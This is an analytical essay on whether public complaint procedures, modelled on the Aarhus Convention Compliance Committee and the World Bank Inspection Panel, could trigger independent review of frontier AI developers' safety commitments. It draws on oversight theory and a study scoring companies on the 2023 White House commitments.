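# Public complaints as a trigger for compliance review of frontier AI developers

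## What a public complaint trigger is and what it would check

A public complaint trigger is a rule that lets people outside an organisation start an independent inquiry into whether that organisation kept its own commitments. People harmed by a World Bank project can start such an inquiry, as can any member of the public who thinks a state has broken the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights. The same right could strengthen oversight of the companies that build the most capable AI models, depending on what those companies have promised and how much of it an outsider can check.

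Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most have published a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a document in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards. It also covers how the company will protect the model from theft, when it will run tests, and under what conditions it would stop releasing or developing a model.

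A safety commitment is any public promise that a developer makes about safety, whether voluntary or legally binding. Many are too vague to break, but some are specific enough to check. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report, its account of the dangers of its models and the safeguards around them, every three to six months. If seven months pass without one, Anthropic has broken that commitment, and anyone can tell from the publication dates. The same document also contains safety goals that Anthropic explicitly describes as "not hard commitments", so missing one of those would not be a breach.

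Developers do miss such deadlines. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. The breach was trivial, but the evaluations took place inside the company, and the public learned of the delay because Anthropic chose to report it.

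### From filing to follow-up

Suppose the seven months have passed and a university researcher with no tie to Anthropic wants someone to look into the missing Risk Report. Under a complaint mechanism, the researcher becomes the complainant and starts by filing a complaint, a written statement of which commitment the developer broke, when, and on what evidence. The Aarhus committee calls a complaint a communication, the World Bank calls it a request for inspection, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that issues standards for multinational companies, calls it a specific instance.

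The reviewer decides whether a complaint is admissible before considering its substance. This means checking whether the commitment falls within the body's remit, whether the complainant raised the matter with the developer first, and whether a court already has the case. Admissibility also depends heavily on standing, the connection to the harm or breach that a complainant must show to be heard. A researcher who complains about a late report has not been injured by the delay, so a strict rule on standing would end the case at this stage.

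If the reviewer doesn't dismiss the complaint, they ask the developer for its side, read documents and perhaps interview staff. An afternoon would be enough to check a complaint about a late report. To check an allegation that the company's security was weaker than its last Risk Report described, the reviewer would need records that no outsider holds, and so would need either the power to demand them or the developer's voluntary cooperation. The reviewer also has to establish which version of the developer's policy applied at the time, which can be difficult when the policy changes often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

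The reviewer then issues a finding on whether the developer breached the commitment. A remedy may follow, meaning a change for the complainant or in the developer's conduct, such as compensation, a corrected practice or a halted release. Follow-up is a later check on whether the developer did what it agreed to do or what the reviewer recommended. The whole inquiry is a compliance review, and its distinguishing feature is that someone independent of the developer conducts it because someone outside the developer asked.

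A lawsuit also begins with an outsider, but the claimant needs money for lawyers and a legal right to sue, usually based on an injury. In return, a judge can compel evidence and order payment. A complaint body can review voluntary promises that no court would enforce, at little cost to the complainant, but it may only be able to make recommendations.

Whistleblowers are insiders, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, lists their reports separately from complaints by citizens. Unlike most members of the public, a whistleblower has seen internal evidence and risks a job by passing it on. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously through an internal channel, and more than one person can receive the report. The company investigates, updates its board every quarter, and decides for itself whether to tell the public about a substantiated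 breach.

An audit follows a calendar or a contract, regardless of what outsiders have noticed. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. That review would eventually catch a missing Risk Report, but its stated focus is procedure rather than outcomes, and Anthropic hires the reviewer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Honigsberg and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account. It also argues that policymakers have neglected the arrangements that let third parties participate effectively.

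### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies, using terms that are now standard in political science. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines agencies on its own initiative, looking for trouble. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on citizens and interest groups to report that an agency has gone astray. Congress appeared to patrol very little, but the paper argues that this didn't prove it had lost control, because complaints could provide much of the oversight. Most of this argument also applies to a regulator overseeing an AI developer.

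The main attraction of a public complaint trigger is that it saves the overseer time and effort. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, observed that direct monitoring takes both, and also defeats one purpose of delegating work to specialists. An overseer can instead ask the agency to report on itself, but the agency, which knows the most, may be reluctant to share what it knows. The remaining option is to rely on informed third parties, who monitor the agency using their own resources. Oversight of frontier AI already relies on audits, which are a form of direct monitoring, and on self-reports such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. A right to complain would give third parties a formal role.

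Third parties also have information that an inspector would struggle to collect. Users, independent researchers and firms that build products on a model use it in ways that its developer never tried. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026), which covers AI systems generally, argues that public databases and market regulators that accept outside reports can surface incidents that a provider's own monitoring does not show. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better from the start, so a low number of complaints could mean either that the system is working well or that nobody bothers to use it.

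People who raise alarms have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, noted that they are by definition groups affected by the agency's decisions, so an overseer cannot simply take their word. Following Lupia and McCubbins, Bawn gave three reasons an overseer might still believe an informant: the informant has given something up to speak, stands to lose something by lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. An NGO that expects to file again next year has a reputation to protect, but a single angry user does not, and a rival developer has a motive to exaggerate. Bawn was not very worried about this, because overseers usually know where the interested groups stand. Congress already knows the Sierra Club's views on air-quality rules, for example, and a reviewer of AI complaints could likewise allow for the known views of a campaign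 group.

Bias in what people leave unreported is harder to allow for. Drawing on earlier work, Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare clients of a public agency to students, who protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but keep quiet when the mark is too high. Similarly, users may well complain when an AI model wrongly refuses a request, but they will not complain when it wrongly helps them write malicious software. Cameron and Gordon also describe the opposite failure, in which an informant with extreme views reports marginal lapses so often that the overseer stops listening.

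All of this assumes that outsiders can see the breach. When an agency wrongly withholds a benefit, the applicant knows they didn't receive it, but when a developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities, there may be no immediate harm, and the people put at risk have no way to find out. This difference seems to me the most serious objection to borrowing the argument. Cameron and Gordon add a related condition from their model of election challengers who accuse sitting politicians. In that model, an accusation informs voters only if they can verify it with almost no effort, because otherwise the politician can dismiss it as fake. A reviewer with access to documents can investigate more thoroughly than a voter, but the complainant still needs something to base the complaint on.

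Outsiders can spot some breaches from public information. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed them to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Six of them (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were still absent from METR's list in December 2025. METR may have missed a document or left one out, but a member of the public could raise the question in a complaint without inside knowledge. The signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including the public, take part in checking their adherence to their frameworks.

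### The White House commitments, scored from outside

The best evidence on how much outsiders can see comes from a study of earlier promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from fifteen AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each. A company earned a point if documents it had itself made public by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

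The average score was 52%. Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 83%. The average somewhat understates how frontier developers did, because the signatories included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not training frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%.

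The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17%. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, scored zero, and no company showed all three measures.

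The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show that eleven companies left their weights unguarded. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also get zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that full openness about security could itself weaken security. The result is still discouraging for a would-be complainant. Securing model weights is one of the promises that matter most for severe risk, and at the end of 2024 an outsider could not have told whether Meta was breaking that promise or keeping it without disclosing how.

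Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately before comparing notes, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, partly because the commitments were so ambiguous. For example, Meta got the point for the commitment to "protecting children" because it works with child-protection organisations, though the researchers note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. A reviewer handling a complaint about that commitment could justify finding either that the company had kept it or that it had not.

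Several companies published their own accounts of how they had met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. No one could settle such disagreements because the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies' actions or inform the public about them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, and regular public reports on how companies carry them out. They do not propose a right to complain, but a complaint body would need similar commitments and reports to function.

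### What is now law, and three tests

Some promises have since become legally binding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so violating the framework can be illegal. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce severe risks.

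The White House and Seoul commitments remain voluntary, as do many promises in companies' own policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A missing Risk Report would therefore break the company's promise but not necessarily California law, and a complaint body that could review only legal duties might have to reject the university researcher's complaint.

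Three questions help in judging a body that handles public complaints. The first is who may complain. Accepting complaints only from people who were harmed makes sense for a dam that floods a village, but it would exclude almost everyone able to notice that a developer skipped an evaluation. The second is what a complaint leads to, which may be a changed practice, a payment, or a finding that the developer ignores. The third is how people can abuse the process. Rivals can file complaints to harass a developer, campaigners can file them to get publicity, and a developer can retaliate against people who complain.

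## The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee: any member of the public may complain about a state

The Aarhus Convention gives the public three rights in environmental matters. People can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason. They can take part in decisions such as whether to license a power station, and in drawing up environmental plans. They can also go to court, or to a similar body, when an authority denies them either of these rights or breaks environmental law. Governments signed the treaty in the Danish city of Aarhus in 1998, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. It now has 48 parties, including the European Union.

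Article 15 of the treaty requires the parties to set up a "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" way of reviewing compliance, and allows them to include complaints from the public. They took up that option at their first meeting, in October 2002, when Decision I/7 created the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. The committee now has nine members, all legal experts, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity.

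Decision I/7 lets any member of the public, including an NGO, complain that a party is breaking the Convention. The complainant does not have to show personal harm or live in the country concerned. The Committee does not require national courts to be this open. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, a legal article on the EU's record under the Convention, explains that states need not give everyone the right to challenge any decision in court. However, they breach the Convention if their criteria for who can bring a case are so strict that almost no environmental organisation can meet them.

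The Committee accepts complaints only about states and the EU. A resident who objects to a factory's emissions can complain that the government withheld data or gave her no way to challenge the permit, but she cannot complain about the factory's owner. The Committee is therefore a better precedent for who may complain about an AI developer than for how to investigate one.

Governments can also complain about each other, but they hardly ever do, so the Committee's work depends almost entirely on complaints from the public. By 17 October 2024, it had received 210 complaints from the public and three from governments, according to *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, a presentation by its vice-chair, Clément.

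### From complaint to follow-up

The Committee first makes a preliminary decision on whether a complaint is admissible, and it may hold a hearing on that question alone. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, reported that one such hearing was on the agenda of a virtual meeting early this year. If the complaint passes this stage, the Committee sends it to the state, which has five months to reply in writing.

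The Committee then questions both sides, usually at a hearing that both can attend. It can ask for more information and collect evidence in the state's territory if the state agrees, but it cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. This lack of power matters less than it would in a review of an AI developer, because most Aarhus disputes depend on statutes, court rules and official decisions that anyone can read. The Committee deliberates in private and sends its draft findings to both sides for comment. In its final findings, it decides whether the state has complied and, if not, usually recommends what the state should change.

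The Committee's findings then go to the Meeting of the Parties, where governments decide whether to endorse them. The Meeting takes place every four years and normally acts by consensus, though a three-quarters majority can decide in exceptional cases. It can declare a party non-compliant, issue a caution or suspend the party's rights and privileges under the treaty, but it cannot fine anyone or order compensation.

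During follow-up, the state reports on what it has done and the Committee assesses whether that is enough. If it is not, the next Meeting can repeat the finding, so a state that does nothing can expect the same criticism every four years.

### The admissibility tests

Decision I/7 requires the Committee to consider every complaint from the public unless it is anonymous, abuses the right to complain, is manifestly unreasonable, or is incompatible with the Decision or the Convention. Complaints must be in writing and include corroborating information. A state can opt out of public complaints for up to four years, but only if it does so within a year of joining the Convention.

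The exclusion for incompatibility covers complaints about matters outside the treaty. For example, the Convention does not require states to provide a way to challenge acts of a legislature. It also does not apply to events before it came into force for the state concerned. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) cites a complaint about two Slovak nuclear reactors that received their construction permit in 1986, long before Slovakia joined. The old permit did not, however, stop the Convention from applying when the authorities later reconsidered or updated the permit's conditions.

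Under Decision I/7, the Committee "should" take into account any domestic remedy available to the complainant, such as a court, ombudsman or appeal, unless it would take unreasonably long or obviously would not work. This is softer than the rule at the European Court of Human Rights, where applicants normally have to exhaust their national courts first. The Committee can therefore hear or refuse a complaint from someone who has not been to court.

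Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* describes a case from Tenerife that the Committee found inadmissible. The complainant alleged that the authorities had failed to provide environmental information about a planned motor-racing circuit. The Spanish ombudsman had accepted a complaint but then sent no further news. The complainant had not gone to court, because a case would take years and the circuit would be finished by then. A general expectation that the courts will be slow is apparently not enough to excuse a complainant from trying them first.

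### How many complaints, and how long they take

The public had submitted 169 complaints by June 2019 and 210 by October 2024, which is about eight a year between those dates, compared with about eleven a year before. In 2026 Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* reported that the Committee had rejected 35% of public complaints as inadmissible or closed them without findings. The other 65% includes pending cases and cases in which the state turned out to have complied. Schneider and Andrusevych summarise findings on nearly a hundred complaints, leaving out those that only repeated earlier interpretations.

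The United Kingdom appears in that collection more often than any other party. A barrister at Landmark Chambers who has represented the UK before the Committee argues that this does not make it the worst offender. The Committee found 20 of the complaints against the UK wholly or partly inadmissible and rejected others on the merits. The barrister attributes the number of complaints to British environmental NGOs, which are very active and have found the Convention useful in their campaigns. This seems right, and it means that the number of complaints against a country depends as much on its NGOs as on its government.

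In response to a complaint about Ireland's renewable-energy plan, the Committee found that the EU could not rely on complaints from the public to meet its duty to make sure that Ireland consulted the public. The EU also had to supervise Ireland actively. McCubbins and Schwartz, writing about Congress, called active supervision "police patrol" oversight and reliance on complaints "fire alarm" oversight.

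The biggest practical weakness is delay. Landmark Chambers' *Ongoing communications against the UK* dates one complaint by the campaign group Friends of the Earth to October 2017, and the Committee adopted its findings in October 2025. In *Ten years a chair*, Ebbesson (2025) looks back on a decade of leading the Committee and judges that it has succeeded in promoting compliance. His main concern is that it has too many cases and too few resources to provide the timely review the Convention promises.

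Since new complaints have not become more frequent, much of the growing workload probably comes from old ones. Each finding of non-compliance starts a follow-up that can last for several four-year cycles. The Committee's chair has proposed that it do less follow-up, according to the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a compilation of EU statements from a June meeting. The EU took note of the proposal but said that closing existing cases should be a priority.

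### The complaint that changed EU law

In 2008 the environmental law charity ClientEarth complained that people had almost no way to challenge EU decisions that broke environmental law. The case (ACCC/C/2008/32) concerned two routes for such challenges. The first was to sue in the EU's courts, where anyone challenging a measure not addressed to them must normally show that it concerns them "individually". The courts read this to mean that they must belong to a closed group that was identifiable when the EU adopted the measure. Pollution affects people in general, so environmental NGOs almost never qualify.

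The other route was internal review. Under the Aarhus Regulation, the EU law that applies the Convention to EU institutions, an NGO could ask an institution to reconsider one of its acts. The act had to be of "individual scope", such as an authorisation for a single company's product. A rule extending the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate across the EU did not qualify. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, the European Commission found around 80% of the requests it received between June 2007 and December 2020 wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of them because the act was not of individual scope.

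In 2011 the Committee warned that the EU would be in breach if its courts carried on in the same way and internal review did not make up for it. In March 2017 it found the EU in breach. The Commission then proposed that the EU vote against the findings at that year's Meeting of the Parties. The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, preferred to ask the Meeting to "take note of" the findings instead of endorsing them. They also wanted the Meeting to delete all references to the EU's court, since the other institutions could not tell judges how to rule. The parties could not reach consensus and postponed the matter to 2021. A vote would not have helped, because the EU's 27 member states make up more than half of the parties and can block a three-quarters majority.

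Pressure continued inside and outside the EU, and in June 2018 the Council asked the Commission to study how to comply. The Commission proposed a new law in October 2020. It would have exempted acts that required further implementing measures and still let only NGOs request a review. The EU asked the Committee for advice on the draft, and the Committee criticised both limits. The final law, adopted in October 2021, dropped the exemption and let some other members of the public request a review. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the findings the same month.

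NGOs can now request a review of acts that apply generally, and of acts in fields such as energy or fisheries that contravene environmental law. A group of at least 4,000 people from five member states can also apply, though by mid-2025 no such group had. The Commission received 48 requests under the old rules, about three a year, and 69 between December 2021 and July 2025, nearly twenty a year. It rejected a smaller share of the later requests as inadmissible and answered more of them on the substance.

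It is less clear whether the new law has changed any environmental decision. Under the old rules, no request led the Commission to revise or withdraw an act. Each institution still reviews its own decisions, and an NGO that then goes to court can only get the institution's reply annulled, not the decision itself. The courts' standing rule, which was half of ClientEarth's complaint, has not changed.

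A recent case also shows the limits of this right. Ziegler (2026), in *EU’s Aarhus Regulation cannot be used to challenge indirectly*, reports that two civil society groups asked the Commission to review its rules on how much greenhouse gas each member state may emit, because they thought the underlying targets were too weak. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal because the Commission was only implementing targets that the legislature had set.

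### The state-aid complaint

The 2021 law left out state aid, the subsidies that national governments can grant only with the Commission's approval. These approvals can decide whether a nuclear plant gets built or a coal plant stays open. A complaint filed in 2015 (ACCC/C/2015/128) concerned the Commission's approval of British support for the Hinkley Point nuclear project, an approval that environmental NGOs had no standing to challenge. In March 2021, the Committee found the EU in breach.

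The EU again had the endorsement postponed, to 2025. It argued that the Committee should treat it differently from other parties because of its legal structure, and that the EU treaties, which give the Commission sole power over state aid, ranked above the Convention. The Committee did not accept either argument. In May 2023 the Commission conceded in a public communication that complying with the findings would require "an adjustment to the existing legal framework or equivalent measure".

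That adjustment came in May 2025, six months before the parties were due to return to the case. NGOs can now request internal review of a state-aid decision, but only if the Commission approved the aid after a formal investigation. They must name the provision of environmental law they think the aid violates, and show that the breach lies in the subsidised activity itself or in something "indissolubly linked" to the purpose of the aid. The courts have never systematically defined "indissolubly linked". The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the findings in November 2025, ten years after the complaint.

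### The cost of going to court in the United Kingdom

The Convention requires court procedures that are "not prohibitively expensive". In England and Wales, the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, so a resident who challenges a road scheme risks paying for the government's lawyers. The main protection is a cap on what a losing claimant pays, which has barely changed in a decade. *First progress review on V/9n*, an early follow-up document on the UK, gives it as £5,000 for individuals and £10,000 for organisations. EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026) gives the same figures this November, though courts can now vary or remove the cap.

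The Committee has repeatedly criticised the UK's costs rules. Friends of the Earth's *UN committee tells UK government to reverse court changes* reported that, before the 2017 Meeting of the Parties, the Committee concluded that the government still had to make costs fair and affordable in all court procedures. Two separate complaints from 2013 concerned nuisance claims, in which people sue over problems such as noise or smells from a neighbouring site. According to No5, the 2017 and 2021 Meetings both recorded that the costs in such cases breached the Convention, and the issue remains unresolved.

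The UK also faced a second set of findings, on a complaint that Friends of the Earth made in 2017 because the government had not consulted the public on the EU Withdrawal Bill. In October 2025 the Committee found that the UK had failed to ensure that the public is routinely consulted on draft environmental legislation. The UK had about a month to study the findings before the Meeting of the Parties in Geneva in November. Barritt and Day's *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* reports that the UK had already indicated that it would refuse to endorse them. On the morning of the meeting, the UK announced that it would also refuse to endorse the findings on costs.

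The UK's opening proposal went further and would have delayed the endorsement of findings against every party until the next Meeting, in 2029. The EU wanted to postpone only the most recent findings, to an extraordinary meeting in 2026. It argued in the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) that the findings were too many and too complex to assess in time. A month is a short time for a government to respond to a new reading of its treaty obligations, especially one that the Committee took eight years to produce. But the parties had followed the same timetable at six previous Meetings, and changing it mid-session would have applied new rules to cases already decided. The Committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the parties, "We have played by your rules," as quoted by Barritt and Leino-Sandberg.

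The parties then agreed to postpone only the decision on the UK. Landmark Chambers' *The Meeting of the Parties* expects that decision to wait until the next regular Meeting, four years later. An extraordinary meeting could take it up earlier, but the Convention had only about $20,000 available for 2026, and the secretariat warned that it might not be able to organise one. The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation in the decisions on other countries.

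The same Meeting showed how much the Committee depends on the governments it reviews. The Commission nominated one of its own lawyers for a seat, against the Committee's practice of excluding serving officials, and withdrew the candidate after the chair threatened to resign. The parties kept funding voluntary and agreed to review the compliance procedure. In June 2026 the EU backed a British suggestion that the review might lead to changes in existing decisions, including Decision I/7. The EU says it wants a strong and independent Committee, and the review may produce nothing more than better deadlines. But the governments that most recently tried to delay findings are now helping to decide how the Committee will work.

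### Why non-binding findings worked on the EU

Lawyers disagree about whether the Committee's findings are legally binding. Schneider and Andrusevych write that endorsed findings have an "undisputed legally binding character". *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (2020), an article in Transnational Environmental Law, describes the traditional view that the findings are non-binding soft law. Ebbesson, Barritt and Leino-Sandberg take a middle position, that endorsement makes a finding an authoritative guide to what the treaty means. The EU's General Court avoided settling the question for the EU, noting that the Committee had adopted its 2017 findings only after the decision in dispute, so their legal force made no difference.

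Legal force does not explain how the EU and the UK responded to the findings. The EU changed its law in 2021 and 2025 while the findings against it were still awaiting endorsement, when almost no one would call them binding. The findings almost certainly caused these reforms, since the Commission's communication on state aid gives compliance with them as the reason for changing the law. The UK has still not resolved the costs problem, although two Meetings of the Parties have recorded its non-compliance.

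One explanation is that the EU could comply easily, by widening a procedure in which the Commission reviews its own decisions and leaving its courts' rule on standing unchanged. The UK has no such option, because the findings on costs require it to make lawsuits against its own decisions more affordable, including those that delay roads and power stations. The British government is trying to make such lawsuits less affordable. A taskforce it commissioned recommended in November 2025 raising the cost caps with inflation, doubling them at each stage of a case, and removing protection from claimants who misuse the courts. Those proposals are not yet law.

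The EU also had more to lose by refusing. The Commission had said that endorsed findings become the official interpretation of the Convention and bind the parties, so it could not easily ignore them after the Meeting voted. Postponement gave the EU a deadline, and both reforms came just before it expired. The UK used to face similar pressure from the EU's court, and in 2014 it was reviewing its costs caps after losing a case there. Since Brexit, that court can no longer rule against the UK on costs, and the UK's refusal in Geneva has left it without a firm date for the next decision.

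In April 2026 the Committee asked the UK for a plan of action, according to Landmark Chambers. The government intends to change the costs rules by the end of 2027, and says the new rules will deter misuse of the courts while meeting its international obligations. If the government raises the caps instead of lowering costs, the Committee can criticise the change, but the Meeting of the Parties may not be able to respond until 2029.

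## The World Bank Inspection Panel: people harmed by a project may ask whether the Bank kept its own rules

The World Bank lends money to governments for projects such as dams, roads and schools. Its staff must follow the Bank's own policies on matters such as assessing environmental damage, consulting residents and resettling people who lose their homes. People harmed by a project can ask the Inspection Panel for an independent inquiry into whether the Bank followed these policies.

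The Panel is the long-running complaint mechanism closest to a review of an AI developer's safety framework, because it holds the Bank to rules that the Bank wrote for itself. The Aarhus committee, by contrast, applies a treaty that governments negotiated with each other. The Bank can rewrite its policies, just as Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Bank also decides which of its statements count as rules. World Bank (2025), the Board resolution that now governs the Panel, lets the Panel review policies, procedures and directives but not guidance notes or good-practice notes. The Bank can therefore prevent the Panel from reviewing a promise by writing it as guidance. An AI developer could similarly avoid review by relabelling a commitment as a goal, so a reviewer would need a rule about which parts of a framework it may examine.

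### How the Panel stays independent of management

The Panel came out of a campaign against dams on the Narmada river in India. In 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own resettlement policies at the largest of them, Sardar Sarovar. The Bank's Board of Executive Directors, who represent its member governments, created the Panel in September 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes it as a political concession that communities harmed by Bank projects extracted from the Bank. In IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, legal academics who helped set up the Panel, say it was the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organisation.

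The Panel has three members of different nationalities. They report to the Board, not to the managers who run the Bank's projects. Each serves a single five-year term, and only the Board can remove them, for cause. Nobody who has worked for the World Bank Group in the past two years can join, and members can never work for the Group after they leave, so they have no future job there to protect. An AI developer that hires its own reviewer could easily copy the ban on later employment.

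Management still has some influence. The Bank's president nominates the Panel's members after consulting the Board, and the Panel must seek advice from the Bank's own lawyers on the Bank's rights and obligations in each case. The Board has the final say on what the resolution means.

### Who can complain

A complaint must come from at least two people who live in the borrowing country, have common interests, and say that a project has harmed them or is likely to. For example, two families whose fields a dam will flood can complain. A local organisation can complain on their behalf with written proof that it represents them. A foreign NGO can do so only if the complainants say that they have no suitable local representative and the Board agrees. An Executive Director can also ask for an investigation in special cases, and the Board as a whole can order one at any time.

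This is much narrower than the Aarhus rule. An NGO that studied a Bank project from abroad and found a clear breach could not complain about it in its own name.

Complainants must also connect the harm to the Bank's failure to follow its policies. They don't have to name the policy, but the Panel cannot hear complaints about actions taken only by the borrowing government. To assess harm, the Panel compares people's situation with what it would have been without the project. By this measure, residents are not harmed if a new road never brings the jobs that officials promised, even if the Bank's planning was poor.

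The rules cover harm that is likely but has not yet happened, and people can complain while the Bank is still considering a project. This matters for frontier AI, where safety frameworks are meant to prevent harm before anyone suffers it. But villagers near a planned dam can show that it threatens them in particular, whereas a model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens everybody about equally. A rule that requires complainants to be directly affected would be hard to apply to such a case.

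### From complaint to investigation

Complainants must first raise the problem with Bank staff and give them a reasonable chance to respond. They can then write to the Panel in their own language, in any format. They can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential, which is important if they fear reprisals, but they cannot complain anonymously.

The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) give it 15 business days to register a complaint, reject it or ask for more information. The Panel rejects complaints that are "frivolous, absurd or anonymous", that are about buying goods and services for a project, or that repeat an earlier complaint without new evidence. People can complain until 15 months after the loan closes. For projects that the Board approved before September 2020, they can complain only until the loan closes or the Bank has paid out 95% of it.

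Once the Panel registers a complaint, management has 21 business days to reply. Management can say that the Bank complied, that the Bank failed to comply and intends to put things right, that the borrower or other outside factors are at fault, or that the Bank and outside factors are both to blame. The Panel then has another 21 business days to decide whether the complaint is eligible and whether to recommend an investigation, and it usually visits the area during that time. It can decide against an investigation even if the complaint meets every formal test, for example because management has already offered an adequate solution.

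The Panel needs the Board's approval to open an investigation. If the Panel recommends one, the Board must approve it unless the complaint fails one of six technical tests, such as the rule that at least two people must bring it. The Board may not weigh the merits of the complaint at this stage. The recommendation normally passes automatically after ten business days unless a director asks for a discussion.

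Complainants and the borrowing government then have 30 business days to decide whether to try dispute resolution, usually mediation. It can last up to a year, or 18 months if both sides agree, and the Panel waits until it ends. If the two sides sign an agreement, the Panel closes the case, although under its procedures any eligible issues left out of the agreement return to it. The Bank is not a party to the talks, and its staff can attend only as observers, with both sides' consent. Mediation can therefore give complainants what they wanted without anyone establishing whether the Bank broke its rules.

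When it investigates, the Panel can see all relevant Bank records and interview current and former project staff, which the Aarhus committee has no power to do. The Bank gives the Panel this access under its own rules, not an outside law, so an AI developer could do the same for a reviewer. The Panel still needs the government's consent to inspect anything in the borrowing country.

The Panel aims to finish an investigation within six months of publishing the plan for it. If everyone meets their deadlines and nobody chooses mediation, the Board should have findings and a proposed remedy a little over a year after a complaint is filed, whereas the Aarhus committee can take far longer.

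### Management writes its own remedy

The Panel reports whether the Bank complied with its policies and whether any failure to comply caused the harm, but it does not order a remedy. It also cannot delay or stop a project while it investigates, although it can warn the Board about imminent or irreversible harm.

Management has six weeks after receiving the findings to propose an action plan. It must consult the affected people and get the borrower's agreement to anything that needs the borrower's help. The Board then decides whether to approve the plan. The Panel never assesses whether the plan would repair the harm. It may tell the Board whether management consulted people adequately, but the resolution bars the Board from asking for the Panel's view on the rest of the plan, except when the Board later has the Panel check how management carried out the plan.

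Before management consults them on its plan, complainants receive a table of the findings and can read the full report at the Bank's country office on two consecutive working days. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and cannot copy or photograph any pages. The Bank publishes the report within two weeks of the Board's decision, which is too late to influence the plan.

One reason to give management this job is that repairing the harm takes money, staff and a government's cooperation, none of which the Panel controls. Similarly, only an AI developer can retrain its model or run a test it skipped. But management also has an interest in proposing the cheapest plan, and the Panel, after months of studying the harm, cannot tell the Board that the plan is too weak. A reviewer of AI developers could leave the plan to the company and still publish an opinion on it.

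Management also monitors its own progress. It began sending the Board a summary report on its action plans in April 2016 and should do so twice a year. The Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) lists no such reports between April 2024 and December 2025.

Since 2020 the Board has been able to order an independent check, by the Panel, the Bank's internal auditors or both, of whether management has done what it promised. For most of the Panel's history, complainants had to rely on management's word for this. To decide whether to recommend a check, the Panel answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether people urgently need redress and whether complainants risk retaliation. If six or more answers are yes, it recommends a check with a site visit. If three to five are, it recommends a check of documents, and if two or fewer are,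 it recommends no check. The Panel first recommended a check in the year to June 2025, for a coastal project in Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

### How many complaints lead to something

By 2018 the Panel had received 128 complaints and carried out 36 investigations, or about one for every four complaints. IPS reports that the number of complaints had reached 186 by May 2026, 52 of them from Africa. In the year to June 2025 the Panel received eight complaints and registered six.

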